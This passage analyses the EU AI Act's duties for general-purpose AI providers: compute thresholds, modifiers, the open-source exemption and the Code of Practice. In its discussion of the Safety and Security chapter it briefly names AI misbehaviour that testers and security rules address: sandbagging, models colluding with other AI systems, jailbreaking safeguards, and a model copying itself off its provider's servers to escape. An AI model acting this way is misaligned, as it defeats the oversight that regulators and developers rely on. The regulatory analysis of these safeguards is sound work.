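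In the first two rows, the company does the same training, but it becomes a provider only when it doesn't know the original model's training compute. The fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule whenever the original model's training compute is above the threshold for its class, as it is for nearly all models. Annex XI requires the original provider to record this figure for the authorities, but not for customers. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for it, or to estimate it from what the developer has published about the model's size and training data.

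In the last row, the second company has to add the compute used to train the weights it started from. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold in Article 51. If the original developer had done the same further training itself, there would be no new model or new provider, but the existing model would have crossed the threshold and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

### A modifier that stays below one third

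Suppose the second company uses its 100 billion tokens to teach the model to find flaws in software. It knows how much compute was used to train the original model, calculates that it has used less than 1% of that amount, and concludes that it is not a provider. The new version is far better than the original at breaking into computer systems.

This could easily happen. DLA Piper reports having seen institutions quickly and materially change the capabilities of openly available models by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of data, using far less than a third of the original compute.

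The Commission could treat the company as a provider without contradicting its guidelines, because the actual test is whether the change is significant. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls the one-third figure only a "rule of thumb". The company's best reply would come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that a modifier becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates those circumstances with using more than a third of the original compute. But the FAQ also warns that each case needs its own assessment, so it falls short of the unconditional assurance that *Kotnik* requires. The company would have a respectable argument against a fine for past conduct, but a weak one against having to comply from now on.

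The Court of Justice might not use the one-third fraction, since it appears nowhere in the Act. According to recital 97, developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Recital 109 limits the duties of anyone who modifies or fine-tunes a model to that change, for example by adding to the existing documentation. This limit would have little use if only companies with enormous computing budgets could become providers by modifying a model, which suggests the legislators had ordinary fine-tuning in mind. But the word "may" in recital 97 implies that some fine-tuned models are not new, and counting every fine-tuner as a provider would burden many small companies for little benefit. The Court could reasonably keep the Commission's test of significant change and drop the one-third figure.

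If the company lost, it would count as a provider from the time it first sold the modified model. If it had kept good records, it could still put together, late, most of the paperwork that Article 53 requires.

The company's position would be much worse if the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified version then has high-impact capabilities too, so the company would also have missed its duties to test the model adversarially, assess its risks and report serious incidents, none of which can be done retrospectively. A careful modifier would test the model before and after fine-tuning and keep the results, whatever the fine-tuning's share of the compute. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a Joint Research Centre expert report, describes ways to measure the change.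 A tester can compare the two versions' overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or use compute and data as indirect measures.

### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from its technical documentation duties, but the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. The licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The licence may require users to credit the developer, and may require anyone who shares the model or a version derived from it to do so on similar terms.

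The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. In explaining what "use" means, the Commission allows no restrictions beyond those on credit and sharing. A few paragraphs later, it accepts licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A developer that bans the use of its model for weapons should be able to rely on the later passage, because that passage deals specifically with such terms.

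The developer also may not make money from access to the model. For example, the exemption does not cover a model that is free for academics but not for businesses, or one that people can use only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertisements. The developer may still sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version. Requiring users to hand over personal data counts as payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for security.

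The guidelines' ban on monetisation may be open to challenge because it comes from recital 103, whereas Article 53(2) itself mentions only the licence and the public availability of the weights and other information. Under the guidelines, a developer would lose the exemption if it let anyone download its model under an open licence but collected email addresses for marketing. The developer could argue that the Commission had added a condition to the Act. The Commission would answer that the article requires a "free" licence and that the recital explains what "free" means.

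### Too many models or too few

Some critics think the compute thresholds miss dangerous models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, although its training took only 10²⁴ FLOP. Article 51 lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, but ESM3 must first qualify as a general-purpose model, which is harder to show. It designs proteins instead of generating language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's indicative criterion. The guidelines also use a model trained specifically for physical systems as an example of a model outside the rules.

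Another objection is that training is only part of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises the Act for attaching no duties to "inference" compute, which a model uses when it answers questions or carries out tasks. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, or letting the finished model compute for longer on each task.

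The Commission's annex deals with much of this, because anyone who starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them. It does not solve the problem of inference, and it leaves a gap for distillation, since a developer can train a small model on a powerful model's output without counting the compute used to train the powerful model. In both cases the Commission can still designate the model, but only if someone notices what it can do.

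The opposite complaint is that 10²⁵ FLOP now catches models that are no longer exceptional. The European Commission accepts that what counts as high-impact capability will change over time, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, and notes that Article 51(3) contains no formula for automatic adjustment. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also propose regular reviews in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in the question, makes a more basic criticism in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

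Defenders of compute thresholds mostly see them as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. For now, regulators mostly take developers' word for the figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, so outside verification is largely theoretical. The defence works better for 10²⁵ than for 10²³, because a developer above the higher threshold can ask the Commission for a decision that its model poses no systemic risk. The guidelines contain no similar procedure for a developer above the lower threshold that thinks its model is not general-purpose. That developer has to decide for itself, and the Commission may disagree.

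Regulators could instead measure what models can do. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models on abilities such as comprehension, learning and reasoning, then combining the scores into one measure of generality. For systemic risk, another report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes deriving a capability measure from existing benchmarks.

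Benchmarks quickly become outdated. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as an imperfect indicator for now because models soon reach the top scores on many tests and new tests keep replacing old ones. It would still give developers the option of a capability test. Timing is also a problem because the Commission wants to be told about the largest models before training begins, when developers can forecast scores but not measure them. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose.

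Some disputes about modified models would remain even with better measurements. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that some of the uncertainty arises because the Act never defines "AI model". Without a definition, it can be unclear whether a company has changed the model or only the software around it, and therefore whether the one-third rule applies.

### No revision in 2026

The European Commission promised to review the guidelines as technology, enforcement experience and the Court's rulings required, and reserved the right to amend or withdraw them. Its policy page showed no revised version by December 2026. The passages on assessing and approving codes of practice are out of date because they describe the procedure before the July 2026 amendment. That amendment did not change the provisions behind the compute thresholds, the modifier rule or the open-source exemption,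 so the 2025 interpretations of them were still current when the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, a date reported in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

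## The legal status of the Code of Practice

The guidelines help a company work out whether it has duties under Chapter V. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to carry them out. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, counts twelve commitments in the Code's three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters each contain one commitment, for all providers. The other ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

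### Who wrote it

Codes of practice for general-purpose AI models were a late addition to the Act. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed them. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation" of the models behind systems like ChatGPT, and negotiators then added the codes during the closing negotiations.

The Code is not really self-regulation, because independent experts wrote it rather than the companies. The AI Office appointed these experts, most of them computer scientists or specialists in AI governance, to chair four working groups and draft the Code without pay. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that there were 13 experts and that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society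 groups. The chairs produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. They finished more than two months after Article 56's deadline of 2 May 2025. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly sent written comments and attended large online meetings. The chairs did not need consensus, and they kept some rules that many participants opposed.

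The Commission organised the drafting of the Code and advised the chairs on the law, but unlike the guidelines, it did not issue the Code as its own reading of the Act. The principle in *Dansk Rørindustri*, that an authority must normally follow the rules it has published, therefore does not apply directly to the Code. A provider would have to rely instead on what the Commission has since said about the Code.

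### The adequacy assessment

The Commission's most important statement was an opinion issued on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties in Chapter V began to apply. The Commission issued the opinion, and the Board issued a separate assessment, to complete the assessment that Article 56(6) required. The European Commission's page about the Board lists both documents. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in the two articles.

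The Commission had one reservation about the Code. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) reports that the Code contains no formal key performance indicators and that the Commission encouraged exploring them in future versions. Article 56(4) provides for indicators only "as appropriate", so their absence did not prevent a positive assessment, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether signatories are keeping their commitments.

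The Code also leaves out one of the duties in Article 53, the public summary of training content, although Article 56(2) lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for codes to cover. The AI Office wrote a template for the summary, and all providers must use it, including those that sign the Code.

An opinion has no binding force under Article 288 of the treaty, but a provider could still cite this one against the Commission. If a company did exactly what a measure in the Code requires and the Commission fined it because the measure was too weak, the company could reply that the Commission had publicly called the Code adequate. That comes fairly close to the precise assurance that *Kotnik* demands. The opinion would be much less useful in a dispute about how well the company had carried out the measure, because the Commission gave no assurance about any particular company. Providers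 also can't count on the opinion to last, since Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission left the Code open to further monitoring, evaluation and adaptation.

### What a provider commits to by signing

To sign the Code, a provider fills in a form committing to follow it and sends the form to the AI Office. The European Commission asks that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, sign the form.

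The Code does not create legally binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. Its drafters presented it as help with existing duties under the Act "without creating new ones". The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an infringement. A signatory that breaks a commitment does lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the corresponding duty. The Commission is likely to notice, because it has said that its enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

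*The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) describes an informal one-year grace period in which the AI Office would treat signatories that fell short of full compliance as acting in good faith and work with them to reach it. That year ended at about the time the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

A signatory's commitments may also become more specific after it has signed. The European Commission says that the AI Office may issue guidance on concepts in the Code. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make them apply the Code consistently. It first met at the end of January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

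### Why signing does not create a presumption of conformity

People often describe the Code as if signing it, or at least following it, created a presumption of conformity, meaning that a company would be treated as complying with the AI Act unless the Commission proved otherwise. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, states that regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the Code comply with the Act.

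The Act does not give providers a presumption of conformity for following the Code of Practice. Under Article 53(4), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, whereas compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity". Article 55(2) repeats this almost word for word. The legislators could have included codes in the sentence on standards, but they wrote a separate one with different wording. They confirmed that codes carry no presumption in recital 41 of the July 2026 amendment (official text on EUR-Lex).

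The Code also states, in the objectives that open each chapter, that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This rules out automatic compliance for signatories, but not a presumption of compliance that the Commission can rebut. The wording of Articles 53 and 55 and recital 41 rules out that presumption too.

The Commission's finding that the Code adequately covers the duties does not create a presumption of conformity, even for a provider that does everything in the Code, because a code can cover a duty without guaranteeing that everyone who follows the code fulfils it. The legislators seem to have recognised this difference. In the 2026 amendment, they told the Commission to assess whether adherence to codes on labelling AI-generated content is "adequate to ensure compliance" with Article 50. For general-purpose models, they kept the less demanding test of whether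 codes "cover the obligations". Recital 41 denies a presumption of conformity to both kinds of code.

A provider could follow the Code's copyright chapter and still fall short of the Act. The copyright policy that Article 53 requires has to respect rightsholders' opt-outs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to using web crawlers that recognise machine-readable reservations, such as instructions in a site's robots.txt file. If the Court of Justice later held that an ordinary sentence in a website's terms of use is also a valid reservation, a signatory whose crawlers had ignored such sentences would have had an inadequate policy, even if it had followed the chapter exactly. The Commission would find it awkward to fine the company for the earlier period, having called the Code adequate. A rightsholder suing for infringement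 in a national court would not face that difficulty, because the drafters expressly left copyright law untouched.

"May rely on" must still mean something, and the most natural reading is that the Commission has to accept adherence to the Code as relevant evidence and cannot demand from the outset that a signatory prove its compliance in some other way. A provider that shows it followed a harmonised standard can wait for the Commission to prove that it nevertheless breached the Act, whereas a signatory to the Code has to be readier to defend its measures on their merits. This difference may be smaller when the Commission wants to impose a fine, since EU courts generally expect it to prove the infringement in any case.

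### What "approved" means

Under Article 53(4), providers must show alternative means of compliance unless they adhere to an "approved" code or comply with a harmonised standard. The original Article 56(6), reproduced by SpringLex (2024), used "approve" only in the passage on general validity, not in the one on the adequacy assessment. A strict reader could therefore argue that the Code was never approved and that even signatories had to show alternative means. Gil Gasiola, writing two weeks before the assessment, expected providers to adhere to the Code once the Commission had approved it.

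In its guidelines, the Commission took the more lenient view that providers could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. This was already the better reading. The first sentence of Article 53(4) lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and does not mention approval, so under the strict reading another sentence would have withdrawn what this one allowed. Recital 41 now also supports the Commission's view. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help clarify an unclear word in one.

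The amendment transfers the assessment to the Commission alone. This should not affect the 2025 result, because the Commission and the Board had both already reached a positive conclusion.

### General validity and common rules

It was never clear what effect general validity would have had. On a narrow reading, it would have let any provider in the EU use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission's questions and answers once described it in roughly those terms. But an adequacy assessment already does that. On a broader reading, the Code would have become the only acceptable way to comply, even for providers that had not signed it. This would have given general validity a separate purpose, but it would also have made a voluntary code compulsory, although the Act did not clearly say that this was possible. The Commission never gave the Code general validity, and the July 2026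 amendment abolished its power to do so.

Article 56(9) contains a different power, which the amendment did not change. The Commission may adopt "common rules" for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would be an implementing act, so they would bind all providers, whether or not they had signed the code. A committee of member state representatives would have to examine the draft first.

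| | Adequacy assessment | General validity | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 56(6) | Article 56(6) until July 2026 | Article 56(9) |
| Form | Published assessment | Implementing act | Implementing act |
| Effect | Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance | Disputed | Binding rules for all providers |
| Used for general-purpose models? | Yes, on 1 August 2025 | No, and the power no longer exists | No, but the power remains |

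The Commission has had no grounds for adopting common rules so far, because the Code was ready three weeks before the deadline and the Commission considers it adequate. The wording of the paragraph suggests that the Commission still has this power, though a provider might argue that it has lapsed because the paragraph begins with the date 2 August 2025. That date is part of the condition about finalising a code, while the condition about inadequacy starts with a new "if" and has no date. Under Article 56(6), the Commission must also keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, which would make little sense if it could do nothing about a code that had stopped working.

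The power also gives the Commission some leverage over signatories. If many of them left the Code or ignored it, the Commission could declare it inadequate and write binding rules, although it would have to justify reversing its endorsement.

### Alternative adequate means

Providers that do not sign the Code have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", but the Act does not define the phrase, give examples, or specify what form the demonstration must take.

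In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that providers that have rejected the Code report their measures to the AI Office, for example by submitting a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. This is a sensible way to organise a report, but it means assessing these providers against a Code they have rejected. If the Commission treated every gap as a failure, the Code would in practice bind everyone, which is close to the ambitious version of general validity that the legislators have just removed from the Act. A provider could fairly insist that its measures need only be adequate for the duties in the Act, even if they differ from those in the Code.

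For example, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must normally send customers who build on their models the necessary documentation within 14 days of a request. Article 53 contains no such deadline. A provider that published all of this information on its website would have nothing to send, and its customers would be at least as well informed. Compliance is harder to argue when the content of a duty is in dispute, as with adequate cybersecurity, because the provider then has to defend both its reading of the Act and its measures.

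Articles 53 and 55 mention relying on a code and adhering to it, but not signing it. A company could therefore carry out every measure in the Code without signing and argue that it adheres to the Code. The Commission ties the Code's benefits to signing, and it can reasonably say that a company that has made no commitment might stop at any time. Still, a company that can show it does everything in a code the Commission has called adequate should have a strong case that it complies through alternative adequate means.

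### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the full Code:

- **Based in the United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
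- **Based elsewhere:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

The Commission does not explain on the page why the list is shorter than in 2025, but all the large companies that Kroet named are still on it.

Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, none of which had been added by September 2026.

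xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In a post on X at the end of July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The European Commission accepted the signature and said that xAI would have to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means".

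Two weeks earlier, Gil Gasiola had noted that the Commission had not yet said whether a provider could sign only part of the Code. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the part of a code that covers Article 53. xAI did the reverse, and the Act has no rule for that. The Commission's decision to allow it is reasonable, because the three chapters cover separate duties and a provider that could sign none of them should be able to sign one. As a result, a customer or rightsholder cannot tell from the word "signatory" which commitments a company has made.

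Some critics doubt that signing is really voluntary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Despite these incentives, signing is not legally required, and Meta's refusal to sign was not itself a breach of the Act.

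### Withdrawal and new versions

According to the European Commission, a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. It must still meet all its duties under the Act, so it needs another means of compliance ready on the day it leaves. It would be unwise to withdraw during an investigation to avoid scrutiny, because the Commission could still ask how the company had complied while it was a signatory.

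Signing the 2025 Code does not commit a company to later versions. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. The Commission says it will invite signatories to sign any updated text, but it has not said what happens to a company that prefers to stay with the 2025 version. Such a company could argue that, because the Commission assessed the 2025 version as adequate, it may rely on that version until the Commission says otherwise. The Commission could end the argument by publishing a new assessment that the 2025 version no longer covers the duties.

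## How the Safety and Security chapter interprets Article 55

A provider that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter accepts a detailed reading of Article 55. The article states four duties in a few lines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands them into ten commitments over 21 pages, plus a glossary and four appendices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the commitments the most detailed model-level rules in its sample, but notes that they bind only signatories.

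### From four duties to ten commitments

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Main commitments | What signatories promise |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | 3 | Run state-of-the-art evaluations to the standards in Appendix 3 |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | Write a framework, identify and analyse risks, decide which are acceptable, add safeguards and assign responsibility |
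| (c) Track and report serious incidents | 9 | Investigate incidents and report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity | 6 | Define which attackers to stop and protect the model against them |
| All four | 7, 10 | Report to the AI Office and keep records |

The Safety and Security chapter cites Article 55(1) beside each commitment without specifying which lettered point the commitment fulfils. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's August 2025 opinion links incident reporting to point (c) and cybersecurity to point (d). The other commitments can be matched to points by their content.

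### The framework

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The framework must explain which risks the company accepts, what protections it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The company must approve the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model under Article 52, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

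During development, the company runs quick, often automated evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. It carries out a full risk assessment before release, and again if something seriously weakens its case that the model's risks are acceptable. It must also review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests the framework is no longer adequate.

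Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model, and there is a dispute about how broadly to read that word, which matters for testing during development. The chapter adopts the wider reading. In its preamble, signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including "during development that occurs before and after" its release. Signatories can commit to that reading, but they cannot change the exemption for development work in Article 2(8).

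### Which risks a company must assess

The Act defines systemic risk without naming specific dangers. Signatories must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible
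- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes the appendix that guides this search. The appendix takes its five broad types of risk from the definition in Article 3. Its examples range from major accidents to child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. The company lists candidate risks, examines what could cause each one, and keeps those that meet the full definition. Possible causes include the model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as "colluding" with other AI systems) and the tools it can use. The company then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

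Signatories have much more freedom in this open search than with the four fixed risks. A company cannot leave cyberattacks out of its assessment, but it can conclude that discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models and is therefore not a systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the fixed list for concentrating on traditional AI safety concerns and barely mentioning fundamental rights except in connection with manipulation. This political criticism also matters legally, because Article 3 puts fundamental rights alongside public health and safety. A company that studied the four fixed risks thoroughly but barely looked for others could fall short of Article 55.

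Others wanted a shorter list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed making manipulation an optional consideration. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product a company builds around a model, and that Article 5 already bans manipulative techniques. The final text keeps manipulation on the fixed list but limits it to manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This limit makes it easier to argue that the risk is specific to very capable models, as the definition requires, although weaker models can also write propaganda.

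Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. The Safety and Security chapter removes much of that uncertainty for the four fixed risks, but the company still has to apply the Act's definition itself to any other risk.

### How to analyse the risks

For each risk it identifies, the company gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. It also monitors how the model behaves after release.

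When the best evaluation methods are too new to be standardised, the Safety and Security chapter puts "state of the art" ahead of "standardised", a choice Article 55 leaves open. Under Measure 3.2, evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as the best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". A signatory therefore cannot defend an evaluation merely by showing that its competitors use the same one. The preamble allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

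Appendix 3 requires testers to try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model would, and to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They should also test the model's safeguards by attacking them. The company must give testers enough time, and the appendix suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

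The rules on the final estimate are much looser. A company may express a risk as a probability distribution or simply rate it "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could run equally careful tests and label the same results differently, which makes their conclusions hard for the AI Office to compare.

Monitoring after release partly makes up for the limits of testing. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement does not apply if the model is no more dangerous than an acceptable reference model, which may be one that was on the market before the Code appeared. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The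 AI Office has continued to develop this part of the process with signatories. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Office discussed how information about real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment at a taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. The Code leaves that decision to each provider that signs it. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

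For cyberattacks, a company might define three tiers. A model in the first can explain known software flaws, one in the second can find new flaws with an expert's help, and one in the third can break into a well-defended network on its own. The company could release a second-tier model only with filters that block suspicious requests, and not release a third-tier model at all. A competitor could use the same tiers but consider a third-tier model acceptable if only vetted customers had access, and both companies could be following the Code.

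The measure requires tiers to be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the company has planned for something worse. A company must use tiers for the four fixed risks, but may choose different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. It must judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, its safeguards fail or the model later becomes more capable.

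CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the timing as another limit, arguing that companies cannot simply adjust their risk tolerance when they want to release a model because they must set their criteria in advance. This is a little too optimistic. Signatories may update their frameworks "as appropriate", and no measure forbids them to raise a threshold. A company could do so a month before a release if it recorded the change and its reasons in a changelog and sent the new version to the AI Office. The AI Office would then see the change, which should deter some companies from loosening their criteria for convenience, but the Code does not prevent them from doing so.

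The Act sets the firmest limit on how much risk a signatory can accept. The Commission has accepted the Code's general method, so it could hardly fault a signatory merely for setting its own threshold. But it has not endorsed any particular company's threshold, and it could still argue that a company accepted so much risk that it failed to "mitigate" it under Article 55. The Commission would then have to defend its own view of how much risk is too much, without a figure in the Act or the Code to rely on.

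### The decision to proceed, and safety measures

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it expects them to become unacceptable soon, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must restrict access, cancel the release or withdraw a model already on the market. Article 55 mentions none of these steps, but if no safeguard is good enough, withholding the model may be the only way to mitigate the risk. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so the rule also applies to models used internally.

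Commitment 5 gives companies more freedom to choose safeguards. The safeguards must be appropriate and withstand attempts to defeat them, such as "jailbreaking" (wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions). The commitment lists eight examples, including filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and opening access gradually, but none is compulsory. A company that publishes its model's weights needs different protections from one that keeps the model on its own servers, because people who download the weights can remove filters and retrain the model.

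### From "adequate" cybersecurity to an encryption standard

The cybersecurity duty shows how far the drafters could turn a general phrase into requirements that an inspector can check:

1. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.
2. Commitment 6 repeats the phrase and gives the protection a purpose, which is to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable.
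3. Under Measure 6.1, the company sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state.
4. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
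5. Appendix 4 lists protections. For example, the company must keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, use encryption with at least 256-bit security, and check at least every six months which people and software have access.

An inspector can ask for the register to find out when the company last checked access. The glossary also makes clear, at least for signatories, that the duty covers a model that copies itself out of its provider's servers. It includes AI models among possible insider threats, and Appendix 4 requires "sandboxes", isolated environments meant to stop a model from escaping.

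The third step still requires judgement. The Security Goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", and the Code does not specify whether these include foreign intelligence services. The company has to consider what its models can do now and are likely to do later. If it concludes that its model could help someone attack a power grid, it would have trouble arguing that no government would want to steal the weights. A company may also replace most of the listed protections with others that achieve the same objectives, so the AI Office may have to decide whether an unusual security system is as good as the standard one.

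The commitment also lets a signatory withhold all of these protections from a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Article 55 has no such exemption, and a saboteur could still secretly alter a model that millions of people use. A company that relied on the exemption would be keeping its promise under the Code but might still be breaching the Act.

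### The report to the AI Office

A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must justify the signatory's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must also contain all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials see what the model did, and choosing them at random makes it harder for a signatory to show only its best results. Signatories may redact the report only where national security laws require it.

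The Code lets a company release the model without waiting for the AI Office to read or approve the report. The company may also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must first send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

The Safety and Security chapter requires a company to update its report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or a similar model has caused a serious incident. If the company deliberately changes a released model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

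The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive information. CSET criticises this for leaving outsiders little opportunity to examine a company's practices. The criticism is serious because companies set their own level of acceptable risk, and in many cases only the AI Office will be able to tell whether that level was reasonable.

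### Does the chapter exceed the Act?

Some of the most contested parts of the Code have no obvious counterpart in Article 55. The main example is Appendix 3.5, which requires signatories to have models evaluated by qualified independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected that Article 55 requires evaluation but does not specify who must do it, and that recital 114 lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. The paper added that there were few qualified evaluators and no settled way to judge the quality of their work.

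This objection is strong as a reading of the Act. Annex XI's documentation requirements also list internal and external adversarial testing as alternatives. If the legislators had wanted every provider to hire outside evaluators, they could easily have said so in Article 55.

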